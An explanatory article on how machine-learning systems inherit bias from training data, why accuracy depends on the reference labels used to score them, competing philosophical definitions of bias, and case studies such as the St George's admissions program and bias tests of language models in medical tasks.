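# Algorithmic bias from training data, and why accuracy depends on the reference data

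## How a system learns from examples and how its accuracy is measured

Algorithmic bias is systematic error or skew in a computer system's outputs that unfairly favours or harms some people. Machine-learning systems, which find patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, can acquire this bias from the examples they learn from, called training data. These are mostly records of what people did, measured and judged, such as hospital notes, arrests, performance reviews and text from the web. According to the *Introduction* to the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, historical examples about people "almost always reflect historical prejudices against certain social groups", and a system that learns from them will often repeat those prejudices. Developers then measure the system's accuracy by comparing its outputs with more records, often from the same source.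 A biased system can score well on this test because those records may contain the same bias.

### From an archive of X-rays to a working model

A hypothetical hospital wants software to flag chest X-rays for urgent reading. Radiologists are scarce, so an X-ray showing a collapsed lung may wait in a queue behind fifty normal ones. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* reviews one study in which moving software-flagged images to the top of the list cut the time to a report on critical cases from about 56 minutes to about 11.

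Nobody can write down the full rules for what a worrying X-ray looks like, or what a cat looks like from every angle. So the developers use supervised learning, in which they give a computer many images with the answers, and a training program finds a pattern that connects the two.

They begin by pulling 10,000 chest X-rays from the hospital's archive, a small number by current standards. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D'Amorim and colleagues, 2025) describes TRIA, a commercial counterpart from Brazil that was trained on 275,399. An archive of any size holds only X-rays of patients who came to certain hospitals in certain years and were X-rayed on certain machines.

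Each image then needs a label, "urgent" or "not urgent", which is the answer the system will learn to predict. Someone has to decide what "urgent" means. In *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models*, clinicians sorting head scans counted a case as urgent if its findings "would reasonably warrant escalation or intervention". Having doctors read all 10,000 images again would cost a great deal, so the invented hospital instead runs a program over the radiologists' old written reports. The program marks an image "urgent" if its report mentions any condition on a list. Real datasets are labelled in much the same way. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) examines four large public collections on which much chest X-ray research depends. In all four, software produced most or all of the labels from reports.

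Next the developers divide the images. They use 8,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning (choosing between versions of the model and settling its thresholds) and 1,000 as a test set, which they lock away until the end. They divide by patient, so that no one's X-rays fall into two parts. The reason for all this is that a model can do well on images it has already met simply by memorising them, and the hospital wants to know about patients it has not met. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, goes so far as to say that machine learning turns on "one simple trick", the split into training and test data. (The vocabulary for the tuning part is a mess. The EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls it "validation data", while doctors tend to use "validation" for the final test.)

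Then comes the fitting. The model is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. An image goes in as a grid of brightness values and a score *p* between 0 and 1 comes out, which the developers read as the probability that the label is "urgent". At the start the scores are close to useless. For each training image the training program works out a penalty, and a common choice is

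penalty = −ln(*p*) if the label is "urgent", and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "not urgent".

A score of 0.9 on an image labelled "urgent" gives a penalty of 0.11, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, then repeats this with the next batch of images, going through the whole training set many times. The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, describes the aim in its glossary as bringing predictions "as close as possible to the target values in the training data".

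The target values are the labels, so the penalty measures how far the model's output is from the label, not from the actual condition of the patient's lungs. If a label is wrong, the procedure pushes the model towards the wrong answer as strongly as a correct label would have pushed it towards the right one.

### Scoring the model on held-out cases

The developers now unlock the test set and use it as the reference dataset, which contains the cases and the answers counted as correct when they score the system. In machine learning, these answers are usually called "ground truth", a term that implies a high degree of certainty. The FDA glossary gives it as a synonym for "reference standard", which in medicine means the best available method of establishing whether a patient has a condition. In the invented hospital, the ground truth is a program's reading of a radiologist's report. *The No.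 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) points out that an output counts as correct only if it matches the label, and that the developers choose where the labels come from.

Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 test images have the label "urgent". This 5% share is realistic because *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20% for chest X-rays that show any disease. We sort the model's scores into three bands to keep the arithmetic short.

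| Model's score | Label "urgent" | Label "not urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 19 |
| Medium | 10 | 76 |
| Low | 10 | 855 |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

The hospital decides to flag every image with a high or medium score. The system then flags 40 of the 50 urgent images and does not flag 855 of the 950 others.

- Accuracy, in the narrow sense, is the share of all outputs that match the reference answers: (40 + 855) / 1,000 = 89.5%.
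- Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the system flags: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged: 855 / 950 = 90%.

A program that labels every image "not urgent", whatever it shows, is correct on 950 of the 1,000 test images, so its accuracy is 95%. That is more than five points higher than the working model's accuracy, even though the program misses every urgent patient.

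The formula for accuracy shows why. Write *q* for the share of cases that are urgent:

accuracy = *q* × sensitivity + (1 − *q*) × specificity.

With *q* at 0.05, correct results on urgent patients can add at most five percentage points to accuracy, and specificity determines the rest. So "95% accurate" means little without knowing what a program with no skill would score on the same cases. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) recommends reporting that baseline, the score from random guessing on the same mix of cases, next to any measure that is sensitive to the mix.

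Raising the threshold can increase accuracy while missing more urgent patients. If the hospital flagged only the images with high scores, sensitivity would fall to 30 / 50 = 60%, specificity would rise to 931 / 950 = 98%, and accuracy would rise from 89.5% to 96.1%. A developer who tuned the system for accuracy would pick this stricter setting, which misses twenty urgent patients instead of ten. Screening programmes for dangerous conditions often put sensitivity first for this reason, as *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* explains, and accept more false alarms.

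AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the system ranks a random urgent case above a random non-urgent one, with a tie counting as half. The table has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of an urgent and a non-urgent image. Each of the 30 urgent images in the high band outranks the 931 non-urgent images in lower bands, which makes 27,930 pairs. Each of the 10 in the medium band outranks 855, which makes 8,550. Another 9,880 pairs fall in the same band and count half, as 4,940. The sum is 41,420, so the AUC is 41,420 / 47,500 = 0.872. This equals the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold, as in *Graphical presentation of diagnostic information*. A perfect ranking gives 1, and one no better than chance gives 0.5. The program that always answers "not urgent" gives every image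 the same score, so all its pairs are ties and its AUC is 0.5.

AUC also has a weakness, because it describes only the ranking and not what happens at the threshold the hospital uses. In the invented system, only 40 of the 135 flags, or 30%, point to an urgent image. The share of correct flags also depends on how common abnormal images are, as TRIA's results illustrate. In a study funded by its vendor, Castilla and colleagues tested TRIA on 1,045 X-rays from a hospital outside the training data and found an accuracy of 0.854, a sensitivity of 0.845, a specificity of 0.861 and an AUC of 0.927. They had picked the images so that 46% were abnormal, and at that share roughly five flags in six are right. In a clinic where 5% of X-rays are abnormal, only about one flag in four would be right if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which is a large assumption. Accuracy would barely change.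 In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) treat every such measure as a proxy for what the user cares about, and they find that researchers often choose a poor one.

### Test cases that share the faults of the training cases

Keeping the test set out of training makes it possible to detect memorisation, but not flaws shared by the whole archive, because the training and test sets both came from that archive.

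Labels are the clearest example. Rafferty and Rajan reproduce a report on a patient with a history of lymphoma who was being checked for pneumonia. The radiologist found no sign of it, but the labelling software detected the word in the report and labelled the image "pneumonia". If software regularly makes this mistake, both the training and test data will contain it. A model that has learned to copy the mistake will then score higher on those images than a model that reads the lungs correctly.

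The choice of hospitals has a similar effect. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled X-rays from two American hospitals. At one, 34.2% of the images were labeled "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the other. Ranking the pooled test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A neural network could identify an image's hospital more than 99.9% of the time, so any model trained on the pooled images could use this shortcut. The pneumonia model trained on them had an AUC of 0.931 on test images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third.

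Models often do worse on outside data, but not always. Zech and colleagues found significantly better results on data from the training source in three of their five comparisons, and no clear difference in the other two. In Rafferty and Rajan's experiments, one model fell from 0.921 on the American collection it was trained on to 0.516 on another, barely better than chance. A different model with the same training data fell only from 0.913 to 0.895 when tested on X-rays from Spain. A systematic review cited in *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* found that most models did worse on outside data, and that almost a quarter of studies reported a fall of more than 0.10.

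In *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021), the American, Canadian and British regulators of medical devices ask developers to address every source of dependence between training and test data, including the patient, how the data were acquired and the site. The invented hospital has addressed dependence from shared patients, but its test doesn't measure how well the system works on data acquired differently or at another site. External validation, which tests a system on data from places or people that played no part in building it, is still the exception in medicine.

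### Language models

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on an enormous body of text without anyone attaching labels. The model learns to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word) from the words before it, and the word that actually comes next serves as the label. The FDA glossary calls this self-supervised learning, in which algorithms "generate their own labels from the available unlabeled data". The penalty is commonly the same −ln(*p*) as before, where *p* is now the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The right answer at this stage is whatever somebody wrote, including their mistakes and prejudices.

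A model trained only in this way continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers put it through further rounds of training. People compare or rate its answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they rated highly. For mathematics and computer code, automatic checks can often replace the raters. Ratings are also human judgements, so the model learns the raters' tastes as well as their knowledge.

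Developers score a model on benchmarks, which are mostly fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, and report the share it gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes benchmarks as the dominant way of evaluating machine-learning models of every kind. The answer key, which someone had to write, serves the same purpose as the labels on the test X-rays. Keeping test questions out of the training data is also harder here than in a hospital, because training data drawn from much of the public web may already include the questions or close variants of them.

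Two questions therefore apply to both the X-ray system and the chatbot. How did the data affect the outputs, and what does the accuracy figure measure agreement with? For the X-ray system, that could be the state of the patients' lungs, what radiologists wrote about them, or a program's interpretation of what the radiologists wrote.

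## What it means to call a system biased

Someone who calls the invented hospital's X-ray software biased might mean that its scores are too high on average, or that it serves some patients worse than others without good reason. Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate and the quantity it is meant to estimate. Social bias is unfair treatment or stereotyped depiction of a group. Algorithmic bias is unfair skew in a system's outputs. The three often occur together, which is probably why people confuse them, but each can occur without the other two.

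### Three kinds of bias, one at a time

A small clinic wants to know what share of its patients have an infection. The true share is 20%, but the clinic can test only ten people. If it simply reports the share of the ten who test positive, its estimate has no statistical bias, because over many such samples the figure would average 20%. Any single sample could be far off, though. Suppose the clinic instead reports the midpoint between its own figure and the national rate, which is 30%. Over many samples this averages 25%, so it has a bias of five percentage points. It is also the better estimate. The usual measure of how far an estimate misses is

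mean squared error = bias² + variance,

which comes to 0 + 0.016 = 0.016 for the plain estimate and 0.0025 + 0.004 = 0.0065 for the midpoint. The typical miss falls from about 13 points to about 8, and nobody suffers unfair treatment. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, give this as a good reason to use a biased estimator on purpose: it can vary much less on small samples.

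Social bias can occur without an estimate or a computer. An employer who knows that a woman is the best candidate but rejects her because she is a woman is biased, even though he has not misjudged her ability.

As an example of algorithmic bias alone, imagine that the hospital's software lists flagged patients in alphabetical order and that the radiologist has time for only the first twenty each morning. Every flag is correct, but patients called Young wait longer than patients called Adams for no good reason. This happens even though people called Young are not a social group like a sex, a race or a religion, and nobody at the hospital has anything against them.

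The three kinds of bias can mix in a single system. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found that a program for screening applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. Its programmers had written it after studying how the staff chose applicants. The program may have had little statistical bias as a prediction of the staff's decisions, but it presumably had a lot as an estimate of who would make a good doctor.

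### Systematic and unfair

In an early and influential definition from 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. Both conditions are necessary. A program that loses one application in a hundred at random does harm, but not systematically. A lender's program that refuses people who have repeatedly failed to repay is systematic, but most people would call it fair.

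They also sorted bias by its source, as Abeba Birhane explains in her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, as it did at St George's. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, such as the need to list names in some order on a worklist. Emergent bias arises in use. Danks and London describe a system that moves from a research hospital, where it might have worked well, to a rural clinic, where it allocates care badly because it is still set up for the hospital's resources.

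The word "unfairly" causes most of the difficulty. Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is biased, because they disagree about what is fair. Birhane's own definition is looser and includes "inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance" linked to race, gender or other attributes, so a difference in error rates can count as bias even if no one has shown that it is unfair.

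### Departure from a standard

Danks and London leave fairness out of the definition. For them bias is deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, legal or moral, and the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They take American job figures as an example: women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both figures are statistically biased relative to the population as a whole. Neither settles whether anyone has done wrong. That takes a moral standard for how jobs ought to be distributed, and facts about how these people came to have them. (Danks and London allow that a shortage of women is the more suspicious of the two, given the history of discrimination at work.)

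Even in the statistical sense, whether a system is biased depends on what it is compared with. A self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs. It may be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh but very biased relative to the United States as a whole.

Standards can also conflict. A program that allocates healthcare affects how healthy people will be, so if it learns from an unjust distribution of care, it may preserve the injustice. Danks and London suggest that developers might deliberately train it on statistically biased data, showing the distribution they want, so that the system could be morally unbiased. Whether such corrections make a system less accurate is disputed. The law creates a similar conflict when it forbids an input that helps to predict the outcome, because a system that obeys the law by ignoring the input departs from the statistical standard.

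The same conflict comes up in research on human recruiters. Cesario objected to some experiments on bias because a person who acts on a stereotype in them may be making no error by the rules of probability. Seppälä (2022), in *How should we understand "bias" as a thick concept*, replies that researchers can still call such decisions "biased" and "erroneous" because the decisions reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination. This reply works for "biased", but it seems less wise to stretch "erroneous" that far, since a recruiter who discriminates on the basis of correct statistics acts immorally but makes no statistical error.

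Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly similarly holds in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022) that bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness". Calling a coin biased only describes its departure from the standard that a fair coin sets, whereas calling a referee biased also criticizes the referee for departing from a norm of impartiality. Kelly requires the norm behind such a criticism to be genuine rather than a mere convention.

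Kelly's account seems to cover too much. In a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer imagines a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul when he should call another, and does so equally often for both teams. He departs from the rules systematically, yet we would call him incompetent, not biased. Kelly himself mentions people who make systematic mistakes in long division. He answers that his sharpened version of the concept may differ from ordinary usage at the margins, but the reviewer thinks the difference is too large to be marginal.

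A program that reads every patient's lung capacity 10% too low is statistically biased. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, it is biased only if the error unfairly harms some people more than others. Their definition seems closer to what people mean when they complain that an algorithm is biased.

Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. Berker, in *Comments on Kelly* (2025), argues against positing one. Kelly replies, in *In Defense of Bias* (2025), that some non-evaluative uses of the word are legitimate. Statisticians have used it neutrally for generations.

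A biased method can also produce an unbiased result. In an example from a review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023), a pollster questions people in only one city, which happens to match the whole country perfectly. A check on the result alone would find nothing wrong, but the city may not match the country in the next poll.

### Bias without a prejudiced rule

None of these definitions requires anyone to have written a prejudiced rule or meant any harm. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Algorithmic Bias*, shows how bias can arise without either, using a simple program that classifies people as good or bad with computers. Each person in the training data has an age and a label, "good" or "bad". To classify someone new, the program finds the five people closest in age and takes the majority label. If most of the older people in the data are labelled "bad", an older newcomer will get that label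 too. The code only compares ages and counts labels. It contains no rule about old people, and the same method can tell skis from snowboards by length and width.

Johnson considers several ways the data could have come to look like this. The programmer might have collected them at a library on the day when teenagers were teaching residents of an assisted-living home to use social media. A prejudiced person might have labelled capable older people "bad". Or the sampling and labelling might both have been careful, and older people might really be worse with computers on average, perhaps because of how society has treated them. In that case the program may have no statistical bias relative to the population, but it would still give a 75-year-old software engineer the wrong label because of her age. Deleting age from the data may not help her if the program can use something that varies with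 age, such as Johnson's example of trust in Fox News, whose median viewer was 65.

In *Varieties of Bias* (2024), Johnson develops a general theory of bias using the imagined case of Mary, who applies to several graduate programmes in mathematics. Mr. T rejects her because he believes that women are worse at abstract thinking. Ms. O sincerely believes in equality, but Mary seems less suitable to her for reasons she can't state. MatGPT, a program trained on which past students went on to successful careers, also rejects Mary. Johnson argues that all three move from limited evidence to a definite conclusion that the evidence alone does not settle, and she calls whatever guides that step a bias. Human vision has biases of this kind. For example, we interpret what we see as if light came from above, which is usually true and helps us to see depth.

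In this sense every system that learns from examples must be biased, because examples never settle the answer for a new case. So although Johnson's theory explains how prejudice can enter a system without a prejudiced programmer, it needs a further account of which biases are bad. Kelly also objects that many standard cases of bias have little to do with evidence that leaves the answer open. An employer who rejects a woman he knows to be the best candidate seems to be one such case.

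Johnson's hardest case is Dr. R, who avoids all information about gender and rejects Mary on her test scores alone. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, Johnson thinks we could call Dr. R's method biased against women. A statistician might accept the same facts but ask whether the scores predict success equally well for women and men, and could find no bias. Under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, whether these facts show bias depends on whether it is fair to judge applicants by a test for which they had unequal chances to prepare.

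### Measuring bias against a stated reference

If bias depends on a standard, anyone who measures it has to choose one. Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, complain that most measures of bias in language technology hide this choice and present bias as absolute. They define social bias as the divergence between observed associations, such as how often "scientist" goes with women and with men, and a set of reference associations. The reference could be an ideal (such as equal association), the status quo in society, or the system's training data.

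To get a number, they first measure how strongly the concept goes with each group, then turn the results into shares that add up to 1, and then measure the distance to the reference shares. For women and men, with observed shares *p* and reference shares *r*,

bias = |*p*(women) − *r*(women)| + |*p*(men) − *r*(men)|.

Bommasani and Liang ask whether a translation system that exactly replicates the properties of its training data is biased. It is not biased relative to those data, but it may be biased relative to society if the data were already skewed.

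This example uses invented numbers. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", so an English translation usually has to add the person's sex. Suppose that 4% of the training sentences about aerospace engineers use "she" and 96% use "he", and that the system's translations use them in the same proportions. The system's bias is 0 relative to the training data. It is |0.04 − 0.078| + |0.96 − 0.922| = 0.076 relative to the job figures, in which 7.8% of aerospace engineers are women, and 0.46 + 0.46 = 0.92 relative to equal shares.

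The table adds two imaginary image generators that produce pictures of aerospace engineers. Women appear in 4% of their training pictures as well.

| System's output | Bias relative to training data (4% women) | Relative to job figures (7.8%) | Relative to equal shares (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation system that copies its data (4% women) | 0 | 0.076 | 0.92 |
| Image generator that matches job figures (7.8%) | 0.076 | 0 | 0.844 |
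| Image generator that shows equal numbers (50%) | 0.92 | 0.844 | 0 |

A system may not reproduce the proportions in its training data exactly. For example, a translation system that always chose the more likely pronoun would produce "he" every time, and would score 0.08 even against its own training data.

Real text can differ from the job figures. Bommasani and Liang found that English Wikipedia associates librarians more with men than with women, although Americans stereotype the job as female. They explain that most librarians in Wikipedia held high posts, such as Librarian of Congress, which historically went mostly to men. A system trained on Wikipedia could reproduce this association accurately and still misrepresent who works in libraries.

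Even after naming the reference, researchers must choose how to measure the distance from it. Bommasani and Liang examined eight applications of "debiasing" methods to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside many language systems. All eight reduced bias on the measure they targeted, but seven did not reduce it on Bommasani and Liang's own measure.

The image generator that matches the job figures is easier to defend against a charge of factual error than against one of stereotyping. If each request produces four independent pictures, the chance that all four show men is 0.922⁴, or about 72%, so most requests would show no women. With equal shares, the chance is about 6%, but the pictures give a false impression of who does the job. If the developers applied the same rule to speech and language pathologists, half of those pictured would be men, when the real share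 was 3%.

Which generator is better depends on what the pictures are for. Pictures for an article about the present workforce should roughly match the job figures for a particular country and year, whereas a careers leaflet meant to interest girls in engineering might reasonably show equal numbers of women and men. A picture of a particular team in 1965 should show the people who were on it, so neither reference applies. Users often do not mention their purpose, so the developer has to choose a default, which somebody will have grounds to call biased.

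### Does a relative definition make the word empty?

Every row of the table contains a zero, which raises an objection. If every system is unbiased relative to some reference, then calling a system biased tells us nothing, and a developer can always pick a reference that makes the product look unbiased. Danks and London write that the term "algorithmic bias" has "little coherent content" in public debate, but they blame this on people lumping different problems together, not on the relativity itself. They conclude that a bare accusation of bias is uninformative and that the accuser should say which standard the system departs from and whether that departure is objectionable.

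A developer can name any standard, but whether it is appropriate often depends on the system's intended use. A company that sells its self-driving car throughout the United States can't excuse crashes in Phoenix by saying that the car drives well by the standards of Pittsburgh. Similarly, the training data are a useful reference for an engineer checking whether training made a skew worse, but a poor one for defending the finished product to the people it affects. Some researchers argue that accuracy, too, is relative to the data chosen.

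Kelly's view allows for this kind of argument, because he thinks that some norms are genuine and that people can be mistaken about them. It also explains why the arguments get heated. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, he notes that people accused of bias often reply that the accuser is the biased one, as we should expect if each side judges the other by its own norms. Bommasani and Liang are more permissive and allow different references for different moral positions. This is sensible in a measuring tool, but their formula does not determine which reference to use.

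Some disagreements about bias will probably last. Danks and London discuss a self-driving car that must divide the risk of death between its passengers and people outside. Some ethicists would count every life equally, and others would let the car give its passengers extra weight, so any design will look biased to someone. Stating the standard at least lets the two sides see what they disagree about.

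Birhane reports a different criticism from Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology, who argue that "algorithmic bias" is too abstract a name for racism or misogyny and makes harm look like an accident for which nobody is responsible. A stated standard helps a little, because somebody chose it and can be asked why. It does not help with harms unrelated to differences between groups. For example, a face-recognition system could be equally accurate for everyone and still make it easier for the police to watch poor neighbourhoods.

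## How training data carry social patterns into a system's outputs

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, began writing a program to take over the first round of student selection. About 2,000 people applied each year, and the selectors rejected roughly three-quarters on written forms alone. Franglen wanted to save his colleagues time and make their choices more consistent. According to a BMJ editorial, *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), he analysed how they chose and kept changing the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

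The application form did not mention race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the Commission for Racial Equality later found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and that being a woman added three on average. Higher scores were worse. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, recalls seeing an administrator use the program in November 1986. He asked the man to enter one application twice, once as a white man's and once as a non-white woman's. The white man's version scored 19, which would lead to an interview, while the non-white woman's scored 37, which would not. The difference of 18 matches the Commission's 15 plus three. When Collier told Franglen that the program was illegal, Franglen replied that it used to be worse.

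Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission. The Commission found that as many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister telling Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven.

According to the BMJ editorial, the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced what the selectors were already doing. The school had taken the program's close match with its selectors as a reason to trust it, but that match could not have exposed the discrimination. If the number of interviews is fixed, interviewing the 60 applicants means not interviewing 60 others. That changes 120 of 2,000 decisions, or 6%, so a program without the discrimination would still have agreed with the real one 94% of the time.

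Counting the students at St George's would not have exposed the bias either. About 12% had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but nobody could tell whether 12% was high or low without knowing who had applied.

### Learning what the selectors would have done

Franglen wrote his rules by hand, but a machine-learning system trained on the selectors' decisions would probably have arrived at something similar. The reason lies in the penalty that training tries to reduce. Take a group of applicants who look identical to the program, and let *r* be the share of them that the selectors interviewed. If the program gives all of them the score *p*, then

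average penalty = −*r* ln(*p*) − (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *r*. A well-fitted score is therefore an estimate of how often the selectors said yes to people like this, not of how good a doctor someone would make.

Suppose the selectors interviewed 60% of men and 40% of women with the same grades. If the program gives these women a score of 0.4, its average penalty on them is 0.673. If it gives them 0.6, the same as the men, the penalty rises to 0.754. Training therefore pushes the program away from equal treatment. The data contain only a yes or a no for each applicant, so a refusal because of prejudice looks the same as a refusal because of a weak application.

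The program also spreads the prejudice of some selectors across all applicants. If half the selectors interview 60% of women, the same rate as for men, and the other half interview only 20%, the average is 40%. The program then gives every woman a score of 0.4, including those whose forms would have gone to a fair selector.

Automation sometimes improves decisions, though. Gates, Perry and Zorn reported in 2002 that automated mortgage decisions were more accurate and less racially disparate than human ones. A program can at least apply the same rule every time, and a developer can change the rule once someone notices a flaw.

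### Deleting sex or race from the data

An obvious remedy is to remove sex from the data. Suppose that 500 women and 500 men apply, all with the same grades, and that the selectors again interview 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The developers delete sex before training. But the forms also list hobbies, and 80% of the women mention netball, compared with 20% of the men. The selectors themselves take no notice of netball. (All these numbers are invented.)

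| Applicants | Women | Men | Interviewed by the selectors | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention netball | 400 | 100 | 160 + 60 = 220 | 220 / 500 = 0.44 |
| Do not mention it | 100 | 400 | 40 + 240 = 280 | 280 / 500 = 0.56 |

The program learns to give applicants lower scores if they mention netball. Women now have an average score of 0.464 and men 0.536, so the gap has shrunk from 20 percentage points to 7.2. But if the school interviews the 500 applicants with the highest scores, as many as before, it will interview everyone who does not mention netball, which is 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The gap in interviews then grows from 20 points to 60, even though the program never had access to anyone's sex.

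Deleting sex from the data gives a much worse result than the selectors' own decisions, but keeping it would have been worse, because all 500 men would then have outranked all 500 women. Real applicants differ in their grades and much else, so a single clue would usually matter less than netball does here, but they also supply many more clues. If a combination of these clues identified an applicant's sex correctly 95% of the time, the gap in average scores would be 16.2 points, most of the original 20-point gap.

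The developers could delete netball as well, but some clues to gender are also relevant to the decision. The age at which someone started programming gives some indication of their experience, but it also differs between women and men, partly because of stereotypes about who programs. An employer must therefore either give up useful information or let the system repeat some of the old pattern.

Demographic information is especially hard to remove from free text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which nine language models could still infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of their résumés after identifying details were removed.

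Deleting race from the data also makes discrimination harder to detect. After the St George's case, the Commission recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, so that medical schools could compare the racial makeup of their applicants with that of the people they accepted. The BMJ editorial called it ironic that protecting minorities should require identifying them, but it is hard to see how else a school could check for discrimination.

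### Associations learned from ordinary text

Text shows which words people tend to use together, even though most of it records no decisions about applicants. The classic experiments on this, from 2016 and 2017, used word embeddings, which assign similar numbers to words that appear in similar surroundings. As a result, the difference between the numbers for "man" and "king" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "woman" and "queen", and a computer can complete analogies by arithmetic. When Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) tried this with embeddings built from Google News articles, one completion was that man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker.

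Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured whether a word's embedding was closer to those of pleasant words or unpleasant ones. Flowers came out as more pleasant than insects, and European American names as more pleasant than African American names. They also found that job titles were closer to female words when women held more of those jobs. The embeddings reflected a harmless preference, a racial prejudice and a fact about the labour market, all learned in the same way. The training procedure could not separate them because the difference lies in how people judge the patterns, not in the statistics.

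Chatbots now use language models that are more complex than these embeddings. But the models still learn by predicting words from other words, so they too can pick up whatever associations the text contains. Developers now train the models further before releasing them, so those associations may not appear in the outputs.

### Outputs more skewed than the data

A system can also exaggerate a pattern. Zhao and colleagues (2017) trained a program to describe what people in photographs were doing. In the training photographs, 67% of the people cooking were women. When the program described new photographs, it labeled the cook a woman 84% of the time.

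This happens for much the same reason as with the interview list. If the cook's sex is hard to make out, "woman" is right about two times in three, so a program designed to make the fewest errors guesses "woman" every time. Each guess is then as likely as possible to be right, but the guesses as a whole are more lopsided than the data. Zhao and colleagues reduced the exaggeration by more than 40% by requiring the program's overall answers to stay close to the proportions in the training data. This method moves the answers back toward the data's own skew but doesn't correct that skew.

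Systems that write text can also get the real proportions wrong. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven older language models by having them write imaginary patient records for 20 diseases. In the records from both versions of Meta's Llama 2, the shares of women and men differed significantly from the real ones for 18 of the diseases. The exceptions were preeclampsia and prostate cancer, which each affect only one sex. The differences could go in either direction, so they don't show that the models always exaggerated a real pattern. They do suggest that such records are not a reliable source on who gets a disease.

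### Changing only the patient's identity

Researchers usually test whether a patient's identity affects a language model's answers by giving the model the same case several times and changing only the identity. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the change in identity must have caused the difference.

Omar and colleagues (2025, *Nature Medicine*) ran the largest test of this kind in medicine. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations (Mount Sinai, *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, 2025). They compared these with a baseline from doctors and with each model's answers to the same cases without the patient's background. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models more often directed patients labelled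 as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, but often only basic tests or none for those with low and middle incomes.

One would expect the differences in scans from a system that had learned from unequal care. The differences in urgent care are harder to explain this way. American doctors have tended to give Black patients less treatment for pain, for example, so a system that simply copied past care would presumably send them to urgent care less often, not more. Unnecessary psychiatric referrals and invasive procedures can still do harm. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that instructions in the prompt reduced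 the bias in 67% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A model's output can be biased even when it only summarises text. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used a London council's notes on 617 older people and made a second version of each with the sex swapped, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. He then had four models summarise both versions. He found no significant differences between the summaries for women and men in tone, themes or individual words with Meta's Llama 3, but many with Google's Gemma.

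Gemma's summaries of the men's notes contained about 5% more words about physical health than its summaries of the women's (15,065 compared with 14,391) and about 8% more about mental health (3,623 compared with 3,351). The wording differed more noticeably. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Of the 19 times that Gemma used the word "disabled", 18 were about men. The gap came mostly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries rather than from invented diagnoses, of which Rickman found only 18 across all four models.

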